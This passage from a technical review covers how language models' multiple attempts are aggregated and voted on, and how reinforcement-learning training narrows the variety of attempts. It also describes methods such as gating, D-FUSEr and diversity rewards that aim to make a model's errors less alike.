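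Aggarwal and colleagues repeated self-aggregation for several rounds with the two Qwen3-4B models, and accuracy never passed the initial pass@4. They concluded that the model can't build right solutions from wrong ones. But accuracy could stay at or below that level even if the model solved some questions that all four attempts got wrong, as long as it failed as many others that at least one attempt got right. In their own later results, a model that they trained only to merge scored 12.1% on HMMT 2025 after one round of merging, above its pass@4 of 9.0%.

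Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, tested the question directly with pools of eight wrong attempts. Ordinary aggregators did badly. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B scored 71.7% when it reasoned alone but 32.9% after reading eight wrong attempts. A version trained with reinforcement learning to merge attempts scored 15.8%. Reading the wrong attempts evidently led both models away from answers that Qwen3-4B could often find alone.

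For each question, their own method, TTT-Consolidate, briefly trains a small set of extra weights on the eight attempts instead of putting them in the prompt. The adjusted model then answers the question afresh. The method scored 69.5% on the same all-wrong pools. With a smaller model, its accuracy on such pools rose from 15.2% with two wrong attempts to 26.5% with sixteen, so it seems to get something useful from them. But over ten benchmarks it scored 4 to 5 points lower than the same models reasoning alone with a generous token limit. It beat them by 7 to 10 points, but only when the pool could include a minority of right attempts.

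Wu and colleagues also checked whether aggregators follow the reasoning or the answers. They took pools in which four to seven of the eight attempts were right and swapped the final answers but left the reasoning unchanged, so that most attempts now ended in a wrong answer. A model that checks the reasoning should notice that it doesn't support the answer given. The untrained aggregator's accuracy fell by up to 52 points, and that of the aggregator trained with reinforcement learning fell by up to 64. TTT-Consolidate lost between 5 and 17. Much of the apparent synthesis in ordinary aggregators may therefore be voting on the final answers, which would explain why copies of a wrong answer did so much damage in Kim's experiment.

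## Training a model so that its attempts fail differently

Selectors and aggregators work with whatever attempts a model produces. Developers can also train the model to produce a more useful pool of attempts, but the usual training for reasoning models can make their attempts more alike.

### How rewards narrow the attempts

Developers train most reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts, often eight, at a problem with a known answer. Software grades each attempt, and training makes correct attempts more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

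Suppose a model solves a counting problem by algebra in 30% of attempts and by listing cases in 5%, and fails in the other 65%. Both right methods earn the same reward. But training acts only on the attempts the model makes, so algebra gets six times as much reinforcement. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, derive the average effect for a simplified model. Each option has a score that determines its probability, and one round of training changes the score in proportion to:

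current probability × (reward for this option − average reward)

The average reward is 0.35. With a step size of one, algebra's score rises by 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195 and listing's by 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.033, so the odds of algebra over listing rise from 6:1 to about 7:1. The gap keeps widening as long as some attempts fail. Losing the second method does no harm on this problem, but the same habit could leave the model unable to solve another problem where only listing cases works.

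### Base models that overtake trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured pass@N on maths, programming and questions about pictures, before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

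Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses explained this result, since a more erratic model reaches more right answers by chance. They read the reasoning on the GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The result also held in programming, where a wrong program almost never passes every test. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's did not close the gap.

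*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small maths model got wrong at temperature zero before training and right afterwards. The untrained model was right on 23.5% of its sampled attempts at these problems, and it solved each of them within 64 attempts. Training had made the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, which helps someone who wants one answer much more than someone with a proof checker and a large budget for sampling.

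### Longer or different training

Several researchers reply that the narrowing comes from how people train models and is not inevitable. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute it to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is (7/8)^256, or about one in 10^15. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. Only problems with no success in eight attempts leave much room for improvement.

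In their experiment, the first five passes through the training problems did nearly all the good. Fifteen more raised the single-attempt score on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights each problem by how much it could still add. These are its results with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, next to GRPO, a common algorithm that rewards each attempt relative to the others at the same problem:

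| | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base model | 64.5% | 88.2% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500, GRPO | 77.5% | 86.6% | 93.0% |
| MATH-500, gating | 75.6% | 89.4% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025, base model | 7.4% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 10.8% | 22.6% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025, gating | 9.9% | 26.2% | 63.3% |

On MATH-500, the base model overtakes the GRPO-trained model by the eighth attempt, so the effect does not require a very large pool of attempts. Gating lowers single-attempt accuracy by one or two points in exchange for a wider range of attempts.

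Yao and colleagues instead had the model learn only from attempts that did worse than their group's average. This pushes the model away from its failures without favouring any one of its successes. With the same starting model, the method reached a pass@256 of 66.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 46.7% for both GRPO and the base model. The gap is six problems out of 30. The base model's score differs by two problems between the two studies, so a two-problem difference means little.

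Their explanation is that training first narrows the range and then widens it if it goes on long enough, as probability moves to better options the model had rarely tried. But in their worked example, the rare option earns a higher reward than the common one. Algebra and listing cases earn the same reward, so nothing would move probability back to listing. The argument suits single steps in a solution better, since one first step can lead to a right answer more often than another.

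In their results on MMLU-Pro, the base model's pass@256 was 100% and the GRPO-trained model's was 90.6%. Most of these questions have ten options, so 256 blind guesses would almost certainly include the right one. The drop may only mean that the trained model guesses less.

Two other studies suggest when training widens the range. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds real gains in pass@128 only where the model had little prior exposure to the task and the training problems were neither too easy nor too hard for it. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that on AIME a 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version, while a 32-billion one never did. So narrowing is best documented for smaller models trained for a long time on familiar maths. Training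 by imitation avoided narrowing in experiments by Yue and colleagues, where a model trained to copy DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

### Equal accuracy, different votes

A vote, unlike pass@N, also depends on which wrong answers a model gives. Consider two models that each answer a question correctly 40% of the time. The first gives one particular wrong answer the other 60% of the time, and the second gives six different wrong answers, 10% each:

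| | One wrong answer at 60% | Six wrong answers at 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40% | 40% |
| Vote of 11 | 25% | 79% |
| Unlimited vote | 0% | 100% |
| Pass@11 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

No test of single attempts could tell the two models apart.

Li and Li (2026) prove in *From Discovery to Decision* that merging several wrong answers into one can never help a plurality vote. But less concentrated errors are not always better, because the right answer loses a large vote if any single wrong answer is more common. Suppose the right answer again gets 40% of attempts. If two wrong answers get 30% each, two wrong attempts match half the time, and the right answer wins a large vote. If one wrong answer gets 41% and nineteen others get 1% each, two wrong attempts match slightly less often (47% of the time), but the right answer loses.

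Li and Li saw the same thing in a word-sorting task. When they discarded answers that did not contain exactly the words in the question, the vote's accuracy rose from 74.2% to 92.2%, even though the remaining wrong answers matched one another more often than before.

Shuffling the input words before each attempt can also make a model's errors differ, without any training. On a sorting task, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B's vote by 21.1 points and left single attempts about as accurate as before. Shuffling works for sorting because the original order of the words doesn't affect the correct answer. Most questions can't be changed in a way that keeps the correct answer the same and also varies the model's mistakes.

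### D-FUSEr

*D-FUSEr* (Baek and colleagues, 2026) trains a model directly to spread out its errors. Ordinary training gives all wrong attempts the same reward, so in the pool of five about numbers divisible by 2 or by 5, the three attempts that answered 60 and the one that answered 70 would all get zero. A reward that takes the other attempts into account can be lower for the 60s than for the 70, because 60 is the mistake that wins the vote. Over many rounds of training, the model would answer 60 less often and make rarer mistakes more often, and the correct answer, 50, could start to win without becoming any more common.

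The researchers use what they call a diverse failure reward. They tied it to the majority vote because, as the example with 41% shows, making errors as different as possible would be the wrong target. They prove that a model has a higher expected accuracy under a majority vote if and only if it has a higher reward. They extend the result to methods in which a model revises its own work, where confidence in a common mistake stops the model from looking further.

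Their second method is the anti-vote. Along with each answer, the model names the mistake it expects to be most common, and that mistake then gets less weight in the count. In the divisibility question, 40% of attempts answer 50 and 60% answer 60. Suppose each anti-vote cancels one vote. If the attempts that answer 50 name 60 as the common mistake, and those that answer 60 name 70, then 60 drops to 20% and 50 wins with 40%. But if the attempts that answer 60 name 50 instead, 50 drops to −20% and loses by more than before. On a yes-or-no question, each attempt can only name the answer it rejected, so under this rule anti-votes never change which answer wins. The researchers prove that anti-votes help under certain conditions, and the example suggests why conditions are necessary.

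*D-FUSEr* reports substantial gains from both methods, for voting and for repeated revision, across three families of models and four benchmarks. It also reports no loss of accuracy on single attempts, whereas using weaker models or ill-suited personas for variety does lower that accuracy.

### Rewarding variety and quality together

A reward for variety needs to be paired with a reward for quality. When there is no answer key, some researchers treat the most common answer among the attempts as correct. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) does this and adds a bonus for attempts whose reasoning differs from the rest.

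Training could reinforce a mistake that many attempts share. *TRUER* (2026) checked the rewards that a small maths model received in this way on MATH-500. About 94% of them were correct throughout, but by the end 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong attempts. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues, however, that these errors are specific to each question, so they push the model in no consistent direction and largely cancel. The harmful errors are those that push the same way on every question. Rewarding attempts for their length alone scored −0.415 on a scale where 1 means that a reward changes the model in the same direction as true marking. A bonus for unusual wording also pushes the same way on every question, so it probably needs a strong reward for correctness alongside it.

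In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues keep variety without a bonus for it. They aim for a model that drops its wrong answers and keeps its right ones in their original proportions. In the counting example, 86% of attempts would use algebra and 14% would list cases, the same 6:1 ratio as before.

Another option is to train a model to give several answers in one run. *Escaping the Mode* does this for questions where the evidence often fits more than one answer, such as medical diagnoses, and trains the model to attach a confidence to each answer. Its project page, *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, reports better accuracy, variety and calibration on diagnosis, general questions and programming. Answers from one run make poor votes, but voting is unnecessary if the model's confidences are well calibrated.

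### Several roles for subjective questions

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, applied both kinds of reward to questions of opinion. In the first stage of their method, MultiRole-R1, the model invented roles likely to disagree about a question and reasoned as each of them several times, keeping the most common answer for each role. Wang and colleagues joined the reasoning of three roles into one long text, in varying orders, and fine-tuned the model on 2,700 such examples. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning with a reward that combined accuracy with a diversity score.

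On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions about people's views, accuracy measures how often the model gives the answer recorded for the group whose role it is playing. A score of 49% means that the model matched the group about half the time, whether or not the group was right. Because each group has only one recorded answer per question, the score doesn't reflect disagreement within the group. Other benchmarks in the study, such as grade-school maths, have the same correct answer for every role.

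The table averages six benchmarks, two of them with answers that depend on the role, for two small reasoning models:

| | 7B model based on Qwen | 8B model based on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 56.8% | 64.8% |
| Prompted to think longer, from other roles | 64.8% | 69.7% |
| Fine-tuned on texts with several roles | 68.6% | 72.6% |
| Then rewarded for accuracy | 72.8% | 74.9% |
| Or rewarded for accuracy and diversity | 72.6% | 76.1% |

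Most of the gain comes before the diversity reward is added, with prompting alone accounting for about half of it. Adding the reward then lowered one model's score by 0.2 points and raised the other's by 1.3. On GlobalOpinionQA, where different viewpoints ought to matter most, it raised their scores by 1.9 and 0.5 points.

The diversity score measures variety in vocabulary, sentence structure and coherence, so a model can raise it without producing a new idea. On a benchmark of ethical judgements, the reward raised the Llama model's diversity score from 87.9 to 96.5 and its accuracy from 75.6% to 75.8%. Wang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.74 between diversity and accuracy, but fine-tuning raised both at once on most benchmarks, so the correlation can't show that one causes the other. The roles all appear within a single attempt, and the study scores attempts individually, so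 it doesn't show whether a pool of them would fail in more varied ways.

### When agreement still misleads

Spreading out a model's errors should make agreement among its attempts a better sign that an answer is right, but how much better depends on which errors the training affects. Suppose a model gives the same answer in more than half its attempts on each of 100 questions. That answer is right on 60 questions, wrong on 20 where the model is unsure, and wrong on 20 where it has a firm misconception. If training scatters the unsure errors, the model agrees with itself on only 80 questions, and the share of those answers that are right rises from 60% to 75%. The 20 misconceptions remain, and users have more reason to trust them because agreement is now more reliable overall.

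Firm misconceptions are common enough to matter. Althoubi cites a study in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its attempts agreed, though the study did not record the exact model version used in each run. Althoubi also cites a study of a detector that looked for errors by measuring how much 15 attempts differed in meaning. It scored 0.88 on ordinary errors and 0.46 on errors that all 15 attempts shared, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training on one model's attempts may not show whether other models make the same errors, as they often did in the Colombian law test.

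Misconceptions are also the hardest errors to correct through training. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so if all eight give the same wrong answer, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing. Wang and colleagues propose their diversity score as a remedy because it makes the rewards unequal again. But if the eight attempts differ only in wording, training will favour the most varied wording of the same mistake. Chen and colleagues instead penalise all eight attempts, which pushes the model away from its usual answer without indicating a better one.
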